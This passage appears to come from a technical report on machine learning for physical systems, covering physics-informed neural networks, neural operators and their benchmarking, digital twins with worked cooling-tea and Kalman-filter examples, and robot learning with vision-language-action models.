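The main objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years by building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat those that tried to imitate human strategy. Something similar later happened in Go, speech recognition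 and computer vision. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more of it eventually perform better.

Physical equations are also knowledge that people build in by hand, so the lesson may apply to them. GraphCast is strong evidence that it does. It was more accurate than the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. But GraphCast still relied partly on physics, because the weather records it learned from came partly from a physics model that had filled the gaps between observations.

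Archetype AI offers weaker evidence. Its general Newton model predicted the oil temperature in electrical transformers better than a version trained only on transformer data, according to the company's blog, quoted in AIwire (2024). This suggests that training on varied sensor data can work better than training on data from a single use. But the comparison was only between training sets, so it does not show that either version would beat a good physics model of a transformer.

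Sutton's argument is strongest where data is plentiful, as it is for weather. It is much weaker where data is scarce, as it is for a new type of reactor or for bridge collapses. Conservation of energy, unlike a chess player's rule of thumb, also remains true however much computing power is available. But physics models can be wrong in practice. *Physical AI* warns that a poor model of friction can cause systematic errors, and recommends testing any model under the conditions where people will use it. So black-box AI will probably be good enough for some physical tasks and not for others, which is a weaker claim than Chakraborty needs for a general rule.

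The conclusion about engineers can still hold, because it does not depend on building equations into the model. Someone still has to decide what to measure, notice a badly calibrated sensor and recognise an impossible answer. Even a team that used GraphCast unmodified would want a meteorologist to check its cyclone forecasts.

Not every engineer necessarily needs both kinds of training. A team can pair a specialist in machine learning with a specialist in bridges, and each may know their own field better than someone who has studied both. Mixed training can also hurt a career. According to Brogan, Miriyev warned in 2020 that researchers who leave their own discipline take a risk with their work and their jobs, and asked universities to hire people specifically to support them. But specialists can catch each other's mistakes only if they understand one another. Teaching machine-learning students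 enough mechanics to question a result, and mechanical engineers enough statistics to do the same, would meet most of that need without making everyone an expert in two fields.

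## Physics-informed machine learning and digital twins

Physics-informed machine learning is the most direct technical answer to Chakraborty's complaint about black boxes. Digital twins are a separate idea, but the two are often used together because a twin needs a fast and physically sensible model.

The standard method is the physics-informed neural network. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple formulas, each layer feeding the next. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) named the method, and the journal version followed in 2019. Other researchers had tried similar ideas in the 1990s, but modern software made them far easier to use.

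### A cup of tea with two readings

Training the steel-beam model meant reducing only its error on the measurements. A physics-informed network has a second term:

total loss = data error + λ × average squared violation of the equation.

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and λ sets the weight of the physics part relative to the data part. Raissi and colleagues added the two parts without weighting them, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

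Suppose a cup of tea at 80°C stands in a room at 20°C. It cools by the same rule as the learning thermostat's house with the heating off:

T′ = −k(T − 20),

where T′ is the change in temperature per minute and k is 0.1 per minute. Someone measures 80°C at the start and 42.07°C after ten minutes, and takes no readings in between.

A straight line through both readings has zero data error, but it falls by 3.8°C a minute throughout. Under the equation, the tea should cool by 6°C a minute at the start, when it is 60°C hotter than the room, and by only 2.2°C a minute at the end. The line's rate of change therefore differs from the equation's by about 2.2°C per minute at the start and −1.6°C per minute at the end. After five minutes, the line gives a temperature of 61.0°C instead of 56.4°C.

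If the software checks the equation at the start, middle and end, the line's average squared violation is about 2.5, which is also its total loss when λ = 1. The correct curve, T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t), has a loss of zero. Training therefore bends the line towards the curve, even without measurements along the way.

The software checks the equation at places called collocation points. Engineers can add as many as they like, because the software can calculate the network's slope exactly at any point without a measurement there. This helps when each measurement means drilling a hole or stopping a machine.

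The data still matter, because a cup that stays at 20°C also satisfies the equation. If λ is very large, training can settle near that useless solution. The method can also find an unknown k from the readings, as the learning thermostat does. In this example, the tea cools from 80°C to 42.07°C in ten minutes only if k = 0.1. Finding an unknown k from the readings is called an inverse problem, while predicting the curve from a known k is a forward problem. An engineer with sensors on a bridge may care more about the unknown stiffness of a cable than about predicting a curve.

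Raissi and colleagues tested the forward method on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens into an almost vertical front. Their network had nine layers and 3,021 adjustable parameters. They trained it on 100 initial and boundary values, with 10,000 collocation points elsewhere. After about a minute of training, its overall error was 0.07%.

In the same set of experiments, the error was again about 0.07% with 7,000 collocation points, but it was 27% with 4,000 and 7% with 2,000. Raissi and colleagues could measure these errors because they had an exact solution to compare with. An engineer working on a new problem would not have one, and might never notice a 27% error. The researchers acknowledged that they had no theoretical guarantee that training would find the best answer.

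### Why training goes wrong

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed that the method can fail on very simple equations. One of these is the convection equation, which describes a pattern that moves at a steady speed β without changing shape. They trained each network at least ten times from different random starts and tuned the settings extensively.

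| Speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

In gradual training, the researchers first train the network on a slow drift, then raise the speed in steps. The same network succeeds this way, so it must already have been large enough. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the physics term makes the loss uneven, with many places where training can get stuck. Lowering λ smoothed the loss, but the solutions no longer satisfied the equation.

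Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, dispute that explanation. In their experiments, training did not get stuck. The loss was low, but the answer was still wrong because the network satisfied the equation only at the collocation points. The same can happen with the tea. The straight line violates the equation at the start and the end but satisfies it exactly at 5.8 minutes. If that were the only collocation point, the line would have a total loss of zero.

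To fix this, they penalise sudden changes in the violation as well as the violation itself. At 5.8 minutes the line's violation is zero but changing by about 0.4 every minute, so the extra penalty would apply. On the wave equation, an ordinary network failed with 144 collocation points, although earlier work had succeeded with 10,201. A network trained with the extra penalty succeeded with 144.

The failure on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into regions, was different. The loss stayed high at the collocation points too, so the difficulty was in training. Andersen and Matsubara fixed it by having the computer keep more decimal places.

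*An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Webb, Jerad and Cartis, 2026) presents a method that makes such difficulties much less severe. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss downhill, which works badly in a long, narrow valley because the steepest way down leads across the valley instead of along its floor. The new method also estimates how the slope changes, so it can take longer steps in the right direction. On Burgers' equation it reached an error of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in under six minutes. This error is billions of times smaller than the one in 2017, though the new method ran on a much faster chip.

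Webb and colleagues also write that overfitting is not a real concern for these networks, which seems to contradict Andersen and Matsubara. The likely explanation is that Webb and colleagues' method checks the equation at a very large number of points, so few violations go unnoticed. Someone who can use only a few hundred points should probably take Andersen and Matsubara's warning about overfitting seriously.

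Theory is advancing more slowly than practice. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses training methods that use this kind of slope-change information, but only for linear equations and very wide networks with a single hidden layer. The analysis does not cover the nine-layer network that Raissi and colleagues used on Burgers' equation, which is nonlinear.

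The most striking successes so far are in mathematics. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Wang, Bennani and colleagues searched fluid equations for singularities, where a smooth flow develops an infinitely steep change in a finite time. They found new ones that are very hard to reach by ordinary simulation, because the smallest disturbance to the starting state prevents them. Some of their solutions were accurate almost to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Anima on AI's *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026) described using a physics-informed network to find a candidate singularity in a frictionless fluid without walls. The researchers had to steer the network away from trivial solutions, like the cup that never leaves room temperature. In the same month, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI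 system's proof that the equations for fluids with friction can also form singularities.

These results are weak evidence of how useful the networks would be in everyday engineering. Wang and colleagues stress that they were not using them as general-purpose solvers, and Webb and colleagues accept that physics-informed networks do not yet rival conventional methods in many areas. A conventional solver usually divides an object or a volume of fluid into small cells and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Mathematicians have spent decades making such solvers fast, and can often predict how much a finer grid will reduce the error.

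### Neural operators

A physics-informed network usually solves one problem at a time. If the tea starts at 90°C, or someone opens a window, the engineer has to retrain it. A neural operator learns to solve a family of problems. It takes one function as input, such as the room's temperature over an afternoon, and outputs another, such as the tea's temperature over the same period.

For the tea, the exact answer is

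T(t) = T(0)e^(−kt) + ∫₀ᵗ k e^(−k(t−s)) Tₒ(s) ds,

where Tₒ(s) is the room's temperature at an earlier time s. The integral is a weighted sum of past room temperatures, in which recent ones count most. For most engineering problems nobody can write the weights down. A neural operator learns weights of this kind from solved examples. It stacks several such sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, so that it can also handle problems where doubling the cause does not double the effect.

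The best-known design comes from Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*. Each layer turns a field v, such as the pressure at every point in a fluid, into a new one:

new v = σ(Wv + F⁻¹(R · Fv)).

F splits the field into waves of different lengths. R multiplies the longer waves by learned numbers, and the layer drops the shortest ones. F⁻¹ adds the waves back together, W is a learned adjustment at each point, and σ is the nonlinear step. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains that waves are useful because each one stretches across the whole field, so distant points can affect each other within a single layer. This also takes much less computation than comparing every pair of points.

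An operator can also work on a finer grid than it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained theirs on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid, where it solved a flow problem in 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a conventional solver.

The original Fourier neural operator is trained only on examples, which usually come from a conventional solver. Its training does not use the equation itself, so it is not strictly physics-informed, though later versions add a penalty for outputs that violate the equation.

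Some newer models are designed to cover many kinds of physics. De Carvalho and Malossi (2025), in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, tested one such model on 12 datasets that included fluids, elastic materials and astrophysics. Its average error was 46% lower than that of earlier learned operators. Researchers usually then adapt the model to a particular problem using solved examples. If those examples are few or noisy, the model may give answers that look plausible but are physically impossible, according to *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026). Physics-informed training was meant to solve this problem.

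### Weak baselines

A claim that a network is hundreds of times faster depends on which solver it is compared with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a conventional solver. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

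McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to the 76 papers. The first was that the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime. A conventional solver runs faster on a coarser grid, so it is unfair to set it to very high precision and then compare its speed with that of a rough approximation. Even the same solver on a coarser grid would be faster in that comparison. The second rule was that the conventional solver must be efficient for the problem in question.

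Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two were doubtful, and only 14 made a fair comparison. Those 14 tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which outperformed the machine-learning methods in seven. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by seven times rather than 1,000. Another method that had seemed 1,000 times faster was actually ten times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so the seven losses are not a reliable estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is more reliable, although it depends on McGreivy and Hakim's judgement of which solvers count as efficient.

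McGreivy and Hakim left physics-informed networks out of their review because they considered it well known that conventional solvers beat them on forward problems. But they also checked what researchers choose to report about the method. In a random sample of 60 papers on it, only five mentioned speed relative to a conventional solver in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat one. A student who reads only abstracts would get a far too favourable picture of the field.

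The case for physics-informed networks is better for inverse problems, though not settled. McGreivy and Hakim accept that the networks have had some success on these problems, but note that they do not seem to outperform grid-based methods.

### Fairer tests

Even a fair race leaves out the cost of preparing the network. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, include it. A neural operator saves time only if the number of problems it will solve is greater than

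(time to make the examples + time to train) ÷ (solver's time per problem − network's time per problem).

Li and colleagues applied the original Fourier neural operator to a problem that required 30,000 solutions. At 2.2 seconds per solution, the conventional solver would take about 18 hours, while the trained network took two and a half minutes, a 440-fold speed-up. But making the examples and training the network had taken about 12 hours, so the network had to replace almost 20,000 solver runs before it saved any time. Including those 12 hours, the whole job was about 1.5 times faster than with the conventional solver.

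Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point for fluid seeping through a porous material, such as water through rock. A network with errors below 1% had to solve more than 30,000 problems to break even, or about 900,000 on the finest grid. An office comparing a few hundred designs would not reach these numbers, but a company that runs the same kind of simulation every few seconds might.

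*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compared neural operators with well-chosen solvers on seepage, a swirling two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on cars. The comparison favored the operators by leaving out the work of preparing them. Stuart co-invented the Fourier neural operator, so he had no obvious reason to be hard on it. In all three tests, the operators were faster, often by a factor of about ten, when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but the solvers did better when high accuracy was needed.

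In the seepage test, training on eight times as many examples reduced the error only from 0.92% to 0.49%. In the swirling flow, the operator predicted one step at a time, and its errors built up.

The car test is closest to industrial practice. The operator's average error was about 12%, roughly the same as a conventional simulation that took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. This could be accurate enough for sorting early sketches, as long as someone then simulates the best few properly.

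A course in physics-informed machine learning at the School would therefore have to teach conventional numerical methods too. Students would need them to produce training examples and to judge whether a network was worth training.

### Simulations, shadows and twins

An engineer can simulate a water pump before anyone builds it. The simulation describes a typical pump of that design and does not change when one particular pump's bearing wears out.

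Now suppose sensors on an installed pump send their readings to the model, and software adjusts the model to match. The model is then a digital shadow, because information flows only from the pump to the model. It becomes a digital twin when its results also flow back and affect the pump, for example by slowing the pump until a technician can replace the bearing.

These distinctions come from a 2018 review by Werner Kritzinger and colleagues, who required the return path to be automatic. Only a minority of the published "digital twins" they examined met that standard. In 2023 the US National Academies adopted a looser definition, under which a person may make the decision as long as they use the model to inform it. This makes more sense for bridges and patients, where few people would want software to act alone. But it also makes the label easier to claim, because almost any digital shadow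 counts as a twin once somebody acts on it.

A digital twin often has to run its model many times a day with slightly different inputs, and each run has to finish before the real object has changed much. If the conventional solver is too slow for this, a neural operator can replace it. Because the twin runs the operator so often, the operator has a reasonable chance of saving more computing time than its training took. A company with a thousand identical pumps could also use one trained operator for all of their twins.

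### Keeping a twin up to date

Models and sensors both make errors, so a digital twin should not rely entirely on either. The standard way to combine them is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. It gives more weight to the source with the smaller variance, the average squared size of its error.

The cup of tea can have a twin too. Just under two minutes after pouring, the cooling equation predicts 70°C. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2°C. A thermometer reads 74°C with a variance of 1. The filter first works out how far to move towards the reading:

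K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

It then corrects the temperature and the variance:

new temperature = 70 + 0.8 × (74 − 70) = 73.2°C,

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The estimate moves most of the way to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer is more reliable than the prediction. The prediction still helps, since the final variance is lower than that of the thermometer alone. The twin then restarts from 73.2°C. The equation gives 68.1°C for a minute later, and the next reading corrects that value.

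If the readings keep coming in above the predictions, k is probably too high. A cup with thick walls might have a k of 0.066 instead of 0.1, which would put the tea at 73.2°C after the same time. The twin can also estimate k from the readings, so that it describes this particular cup. In a machine, a slow change in a number like k may be the first sign of wear.

A weakness of the filter is that its new variance does not depend on the sensor's reading. If the thermometer failed and showed 95°C, the estimate would jump to 90°C, hotter than the tea was when poured, yet the variance would be the same as for a normal reading. Engineers guard against this by checking the gap between the prediction and the reading. With these variances, the gap should typically be about 2.2°C, the square root of 4 + 1. A gap of 4°C is unremarkable, but a gap of 25°C means someone should check the thermometer. A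 sensor that always reads two degrees too high is much harder to detect.

Advanced sensing could improve a twin. A second thermometer of the same quality would reduce the variance from 0.8 to 0.44, provided that the two thermometers' errors were independent. If both stood in the same draught, they would tend to be wrong together, and the gain would be smaller. A different kind of sensor, or one in a better place, may then help more than another copy. For example, a few strain gauges on a bridge can miss dangerous strain between them, while an optical fibre along its length can measure strain at thousands of points. But no filter can recover what the sensors miss altogether, such as a crack too small to affect any reading.

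### A twin tested on patients

Diabetes care is one of the better-measured uses of digital twins. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with software that adjusts the dose throughout the day. Most of this software doesn't adapt as its user's body changes.

In 2025 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a randomised trial of a system meant to fix this. The sensor and pump sent their data to a cloud service, which fitted a mathematical model of glucose and insulin, or digital twin, to each person. Every two weeks, the service used the twin to improve the pump's settings. Patients could also replay past days on their twin to see what would have happened with a different setting or dose.

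Seventy-two people completed the six-month trial. Each received both the twin and a simpler service that offered charts and statistics, in random order. With the twin, the share of the day patients spent in the healthy glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, a gain of a little over an hour a day. Results on a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months also improved slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. The simpler service produced no measurable improvement over the pump's own software.

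The gain is modest, but these patients already had automated pumps and fairly good control, so they had less room to improve. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the better settings and how much from patients learning from the replays. The trial is still much stronger evidence than showing that a twin matches past data, because it measured whether patients were better off.

### Conditions a twin has not seen

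A twin can look more accurate than it is while its sensors keep correcting it. Suppose the tea is at 73.2°C and its twin uses k = 0.1 when the true value is 0.066. The twin's prediction for one minute ahead is off by only 1.7°C, and the next reading removes most of the error. Its prediction for fifteen minutes ahead, with no readings in between, is off by about 8°C. A fair test therefore has to withhold sensor data for as long as users will want to predict ahead.

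Testing the twin is harder for conditions that have never occurred. A bridge's twin may have ten years of data on ordinary traffic and weather when its operator has to decide whether to close the bridge in a record flood. Conservation of energy still holds in a flood, but the numbers in the twin's equations may be wrong. For instance, fast water can wash away the soil around the foundations and make the bridge less stiff than it was in any of the data. Even the tea model has this problem. Tea near boiling point loses a lot of heat by evaporation, so a k fitted to lukewarm tea would predict too slow a fall in temperature.

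Engineers can test for some of this by leaving the worst storm on record out of the fitting and checking whether the twin predicts it. They can also load a spare part until it breaks, or compare the twin with a detailed conventional simulation of the flood. Each test covers only part of the question, and the simulation may share the twin's mistaken assumptions.

The twin can also warn its operator when conditions fall outside the range of its data, but a simple range check would miss some failures. In Huang and Stuart's car test, the worst prediction was for a fairly tall car with strong changes in pressure over its bonnet. The car came from the same collection of designs as those in the training data, so its measurements might well have looked normal. A better check would also look for unusual combinations of features, or compare several separately trained models and warn the operator when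 their predictions disagree.

Medicine offers fewer ways to test a digital twin, because doctors cannot make patients ill for the purpose. A fever or a course of steroids can sharply change how much insulin a person needs, and a twin fitted to ordinary weeks may recommend too little for several days before it adjusts to the new data. Until someone has tested the twin on such days, patients are safer following their doctor's sick-day plan than the twin's advice.

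## Intelligent robots and autonomous vehicles

An operator can check a digital twin's advice to close a bridge before acting on it, but there is rarely time to check a robot's actions because it acts many times a second. Each movement also changes what the robot's cameras show next, so one small error can lead it into a situation that its training never covered. Much of robot training is meant to address this problem.

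### Copying people

The simplest way to train a robot is to have it imitate a person. Someone steers the robot's arms by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. Engineers call each recording a demonstration. They fit a model that predicts the person's movement from the images, much as the beam model predicted the sag from the weight.

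Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so if the gripper closes a centimetre to one side of the towel's corner, the model may have no example of what to do next, and a wrong move takes it further off course. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a van that steered by camera. His training images showed only competent driving, so he added altered images in which the van seemed to have drifted, together with the steering that would bring it back.

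In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a more general remedy. They let the model act, then asked an expert for the right action in the situations it had reached. They also showed that with plain copying, the total error can grow with the square of a task's length, so a task ten times as long could produce up to 100 times as much error.

Robot companies still work in a similar way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle of collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to collect next. Physical Intelligence, an American company, sells access to its models, which customers adapt to their own machines. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this cycle before its two-armed robot could smooth the rough edges of spacers used in the robot itself.

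### Trial and error in simulation

Imitation needs a person who can do the task with the robot's body, which is difficult if the robot has four legs. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result. The software tries different actions and adjusts the model to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes early rewards count slightly more. For a walking robot, engineers might reward forward speed and subtract points for falls and wasted energy.

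A real robot would wear out from falling long before it learned to walk by trial and error, so in 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a model in simulation, running thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The model learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and it then worked on a real robot.

It doesn't always transfer so well. The loss of performance on real hardware is the sim-to-real gap, and a sliding box shows how it arises. If a robot gives a box a push that starts it moving at speed v, the box slides a distance of

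v² / (2μg),

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures friction. Suppose the robot must slide the box 50 cm. In a simulator with μ = 0.3, it learns to push at 1.7 metres per second. If the real table has μ = 0.2, the same push sends the box 75 cm, perhaps over the edge.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulator's settings, a method known as domain randomisation. To train a robot to push a box on a table, they might draw a new friction value between 0.2 and 0.4 for every attempt, and also vary the weights, lighting and motor delays. No single push works across that range, so training favours strategies that adapt, such as keeping a hand on the box and watching where it goes. The method therefore works best when the robot can sense how the box is moving and respond. However, a robot trained for many different tables may be slower than one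 tuned to the table it is using.

In 2019, OpenAI used domain randomisation extensively to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, giving it the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Even after this training, the real hand often dropped the cube. It completed about 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of those with the hardest scrambles.

Contact between fingers and objects is harder to simulate than walking, and soft materials such as cloth are harder still. Many developers therefore combine simulated practice with real demonstrations. NVIDIA reports that adding large amounts of simulated data to a small set of real demonstrations raised success rates by 38% on average.

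### From pictures and words to movement

Both methods traditionally produced systems that could do only one task, such as folding towels or turning a cube. A vision-language-action model is meant to be more general. It takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot movements.

Google's RT-2, which learned from pictures and text as well as robot demonstrations, made the approach famous in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares that moment to the release of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training for each.

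Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a much newer model of this kind, has about 5 billion parameters (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). Most of them belong to a network that began as Gemma 3, a Google model for images and text. A smaller network of 860 million parameters generates the robot's movements. The input includes views from up to four cameras, up to six earlier frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".

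The input can also contain labels for speed, quality and mistakes, which let the developers use bad demonstrations as well as good ones. During training, a clumsy attempt might be labeled 2 out of 5 for quality. When the robot is working, the software always sets the labels to a quality of 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues removed these labels, the robot did worse on every task they tested this way, especially in how much it finished per hour.

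The model outputs movement commands in chunks of 50. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk, and so corrects its plan two or three times a second. Planning in chunks keeps the motion smooth and gives the model time to calculate. The developers also trained the model to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds.

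Generating a chunk is harder than predicting the sag of a beam because there is often more than one right answer. Suppose half the demonstrations pass 10 cm to the left of a cup and half pass 10 cm to the right. A model that minimised squared error would predict the average path and hit the cup.

π0.7 avoids this with a technique called flow matching, which starts with random movements and turns them into realistic ones. In training, the software mixes a random movement x₀ with a demonstrated one x₁:

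x = (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁,

where s runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished movement. The network sees the mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new chunk, the software starts from noise and takes five steps, each a fifth of the predicted direction.

For the cup, suppose the random starting points typically lie about 10 cm from the middle. If a point starts 5 cm to the right, a perfectly trained network would move it to 4.0, 3.3, 3.4, 6.0 and finally 10 cm. The early steps move it towards the middle because both routes are still possible, and the last two move it out to the right-hand route. A point that starts 5 cm to the left would end on the left. A real chunk contains 50 commands for every joint instead of one sideways distance, but the calculation is the same.

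### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will change. Robots can use one to picture a goal before moving towards it. For the instruction "open the fridge door", π0.7's world model generates an image of the near future in which the gripper is holding the handle and the door is ajar. It generates a new image when the robot moves to the next part of the task, or after four seconds.

The image shows details that the instruction leaves out, such as where to grip. The world model also began as a general image generator, so its training data included many more fridges than any robot has opened. Ai and colleagues found that the images helped with unusual instructions, such as picking up "an object I would use to eat soup".

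Other systems predict the future and the robot's movements together. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how the scene will look, its three-dimensional shape and what objects it contains. On precise two-armed tasks, the model performed up to two to six times as well as the strongest alternatives. Users can switch off some of the predictions when speed matters more.

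World models can also produce training data. NVIDIA used one to generate artificial robot recordings from a few real ones, and says this let it develop an earlier version of GR00T, its model for humanoid robots, in 36 hours instead of months. But a generated video can show something impossible, such as a gripper passing through a mug. An ordinary video model only learns to make its output resemble other videos, without the penalty for breaking known equations that a physics-informed network has.

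### What the newest robots can do

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a robot that can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf. The model can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. The company's own test results, collected in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, vary widely by task.

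| Task | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Pick up from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Pick up and place objects | Franka Duo, two arms with simple grippers | 74.2% |
| Pick up from a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 44% |
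| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 32% |

Screwing in a bulb is much harder than unscrewing one, probably because the threads have to line up first. The low scores also suggest that a demonstration video is poor evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails the ziplock bag task three times in five can still be filmed doing it perfectly.

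Google DeepMind followed this with a new version in November. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that it should learn new skills faster. NVIDIA put GR00T N1.7 into early commercial use in the spring and promised its successor, N2, for the end of 2026, according to *NVIDIA GR00T N1.7 goes commercial* (2026). The company claims N2 succeeds more than twice as often as the leading rival models.

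π0.7 did well at tasks on which the company had trained it. It roughly matched specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it was faster than they were at the last two. Its best result on new hardware was to fold a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms that had no laundry training. It did this about as well as skilled human operators managed on their first attempts with the same arms. Entirely new tasks were more difficult. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot first needed a person to talk it through each step. Ai and colleagues ran these tests themselves and compared π0.7 mostly with the company's earlier models, so they say little about how it ranks against Google DeepMind's or NVIDIA's.

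General language models, which control a robot by writing code for it, have recently become serious competitors to all of these. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now lead it, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

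They are still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully succeeds one time in ten. Each attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12 in computing, so each success takes about 30 minutes and $115, including the failed attempts. Playground calculates that the success rate would reach nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The gap between these forecasts is a reason for caution, since much of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart.

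If general models keep their lead, students at the School may need to spend less time training robot models and more time testing them and working on the machinery itself.

### Why long tasks fail

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps sounds dependable. If it has to complete 20 steps in a row, and a failure at any of them ruins the task, its chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

It would need to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps to finish the task 95% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they often occur together, for example when bad lighting affects the whole task.

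Correcting errors is usually more practical than avoiding nearly all of them. If the robot detects every failure and retries the step once, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and it finishes the whole task 95% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, it finishes about 59% of the time. A second attempt also has to be possible, as it is after dropping a spoon but not after breaking an egg.

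Google DeepMind assigns checking to a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans the steps, passes each to the vision-language-action model, follows progress and tries another approach if a step fails. Parada says the two models together can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Timing also matters because the world keeps moving while the model calculates. For example, a robot that detects an overfilled glass two seconds late has already spilled the water. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, argue that good spatial reasoning must also keep up with events.

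### Where robot data come from

GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, as Lee notes. A person reading at normal speed would need about 15 million hours to read that much text. By comparison, Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations, which was an unusually large collection. Recording each hour requires a robot and an operator, and some of the data is useless for a robot with different arms.

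Robots at work can supply some of the missing data. Physical Intelligence's customers use its models in kitchens, warehouses and a wheel loader in Utah. According to Physical Intelligence, a customer that packs online orders says its robots became faster and more reliable with each new model from π0 to π0.6. But robots have to be fairly good before anyone will put them to work, so this source of data grows slowly at first.

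Video of people is much cheaper. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports a sixfold rise in the robots' success at chores after the first month. That is encouraging, though the rise could be from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. Dyna Robotics (2026), another American company, trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, about 170 years of waking life.

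Such video shows hands and objects but not how hard the fingers press, and a human hand doesn't move like a robot's gripper. Developers can get around the second problem by having software sort the changes between video frames into a small set of codes, training a model to predict the codes, and then using a few real demonstrations to translate them into robot movements. NVIDIA applied this method to 181,000 internet videos and improved performance on real tasks by about 6%.

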